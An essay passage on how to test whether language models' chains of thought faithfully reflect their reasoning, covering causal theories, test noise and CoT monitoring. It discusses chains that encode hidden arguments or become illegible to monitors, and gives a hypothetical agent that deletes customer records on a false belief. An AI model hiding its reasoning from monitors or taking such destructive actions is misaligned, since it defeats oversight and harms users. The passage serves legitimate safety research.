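Training for the unlearning measure, in which forgetting a step should change the answer, carried over to the other measures more reliably, improving them in 47 of 55 cases. Those cases include a fifth measure, which leaves the chain unchanged and compares the parts of the question that influence the chain with those that influence the answer. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the unlearning measure as a training target, but they acknowledge that there is no gold standard for faithfulness and that they did not test whether any of the measures is valid.

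### Telling noise from theory

Repeating a test is the simplest way to estimate its noise. If a test gives a different label on 15% of items when researchers rerun it with new random draws or another judge, noise is enough to explain a similar rate of disagreement with a second test. Researchers can compare rankings as well as pass rates to remove the effect of thresholds. They also need to check that both tests address the same claim about the same variable.

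Any remaining disagreement may come from the theories the tests assume. If so, based on the table of cases, removal and patching should conflict mostly on easy questions, where models are likely to have backups. There is no particular reason to expect noise to produce that pattern.

Patterns in test scores can still mislead. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests on hinted questions, Llama 3 8B's chains rarely passed the ellipsis test, largely because the hint often led the model to write empty or broken chains. A model's ability can also affect its score. Lanham and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model depended more on its chains than smaller or larger models in the same family did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* examines whether this pattern holds for other models, and its title suggests that the measure may partly reflect a model's accuracy.

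### One theory or several

Using the same theory for every test would remove much of the conflict, make results easier to compare, and prevent anyone from choosing a theory to get a convenient verdict. Interventionism is the natural candidate because nearly every test is an intervention and the theory already distinguishes total, direct and contributing causes. But a single verdict loses information. For 204 + 443, the chain of thought supplied the answer, but the answer would have been the same without it, and someone may need to know either fact.

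In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall argues that dependence and production, which Lee and Bareinboim combine, are fundamentally different kinds of causation. A cause with an idle backup produces an effect that doesn't depend on it, because the backup would have produced the effect anyway. Skipping a check that would have prevented an error doesn't produce the error, but the error depends on the skip.

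Hall's position is a form of causal pluralism, the view that there is more than one kind or concept of causation. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, call Hall probably the most influential pluralist about the concept. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, objects that two concepts would make causal talk ambiguous throughout science and everyday life, and proposes that people discuss a single causal reality at two levels. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, finds that none of the main accounts fully explains causation in other terms, but that some of them complement each other.

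Strevens's view suits language models because a run has one set of activations, however anyone describes it. But whether dependence and production are two kinds of causation or two descriptions of one kind makes little difference to testing, since a researcher can report both.

The more serious objection to pluralism is that a developer whose model fails one test could adopt a theory on which it passes. Pluralists can avoid this by choosing the theory according to how the result will be used, and by fixing that use before anyone runs the test. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly holds that no single measure of an explanation's quality is enough for every application.

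### Whether faithfulness is a causal matter

A more radical view is that the chain's effect on the answer is the wrong thing to test. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, argues that researchers had come to call a chain faithful when the answer was a function of the chain alone, and that this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chain to reflect the model's actual reasoning.

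It isn't necessary because the chain and the answer can have a common cause:

- chain ← internal reasoning → answer

On an easy question, the chain of thought and the answer may both reflect a result the model had already computed. The answer's dependence on the chain isn't enough to show that the stated reason produced it, because the chain might state one argument for A while its wording encodes another, hidden argument for A.

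nostalgebraist also doubts that the property is desirable. Imagine that a machine takes over your voice and makes you say that everyone in France speaks Italian. It then returns control just as you have to name the main language of Paris. "French" is the honest answer, but an experimenter who had planted the error would call it unfaithful. This is a good objection to treating every ignored error as a fault. It has less force against resampling, which uses sentences that the model might have written anyway.

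The common-cause argument also counts against the weaker claim that a faithful chain must be one of the answer's causes. But faithfulness still depends on causation, because a chain that transcribes earlier internal reasoning is faithful only if that reasoning caused the answer. In the hidden-argument case, the cause stated in the chain is wrong. Faithfulness therefore seems to be accuracy about what caused the answer, whether or not the chain was itself a cause. Patching and decision-rule tests can provide evidence of what caused the answer in cases where removing the chain can't.

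### Matching the theory to the use

Suppose an AI agent writes "this database is a test copy" and deletes a customer's records. An investigator wants to know what caused the deletion in this run, so the relevant ideas are production and actual causation. With the model's weights and the original random draws, the investigator can replay the run, patch the activations that carried the false belief, and see whether the agent still deletes the records when other facts of the run are held fixed.

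The investigator also needs to know whether the deletion depended on the false sentence. The agent may also have had an instruction to free up storage, which would have led it to delete the records anyway. In that case the false sentence produced the deletion, but correcting it would not have saved the data. Pluralism handles this well, provided that the investigator reports both the production and the lack of dependence. If only the text of the run survives, the investigator may be unable to establish either.

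Someone predicting the effect of a change, such as a developer who plans to shorten a model's chains of thought, needs to know the total effect of that change under the conditions in which people will use the model. Which source produced the answers in past runs matters less, because any backup can take over after the change. If a removal test finds no effect, that is the right prediction, even though it is a poor account of how the model used to reach its answers.

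To predict the effect of a planned change, a test must make that same change. Deleting a sentence from finished reasoning chains does not predict what happens after training a model to omit such sentences, because training changes the model as well as the text. In the FaithMATE experiments, training for faithfulness also raised accuracy on the science questions by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points but left it almost unchanged on the logic questions, which no test on a fixed model would have revealed. Interventionism fits this kind of prediction best because it requires the researcher to specify the change.

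Monitoring fits none of the four theories neatly. A monitor, whether a person or another model, reads chains to catch misbehaviour, so it needs them to contain enough information about what the model is doing. METR framed the question this way. A chain can provide that information even if it only shares a cause with the answer. It may also cause the answer without providing the information, because the influential part is illegible or the chain leaves out a hint.

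Causal evidence still helps to predict whether monitoring will keep working. If a model can't carry out a harmful plan without writing it down, the plan has to appear in the text in some form. A commenter on *AI CoT Reasoning Is Often Unfaithful* argues that hint tests provide little evidence about such cases, because a model can use a simple hint without any written reasoning, whereas a complicated plan may need many sequential steps. nostalgebraist makes a related point about filler dots, which can give a model more parallel computation but don't carry intermediate results from one step to the next.

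The relevant claim is therefore a general one, that the model depends on having a chain for tasks hard enough to be dangerous. Removal tests suit this claim well because they can reveal a backup that would let the model act without writing anything, which the developer needs to know about. But a model could need its chain and still write it in a form that a monitor can't interpret, so the developer also has to measure how often the monitor catches known misbehaviour. Both tests have to be repeated after further training. nostalgebraist expects chains to become unfaithful when training puts pressure on a model not to reveal its reasoning, and results from before such training would no longer be a safe guide.
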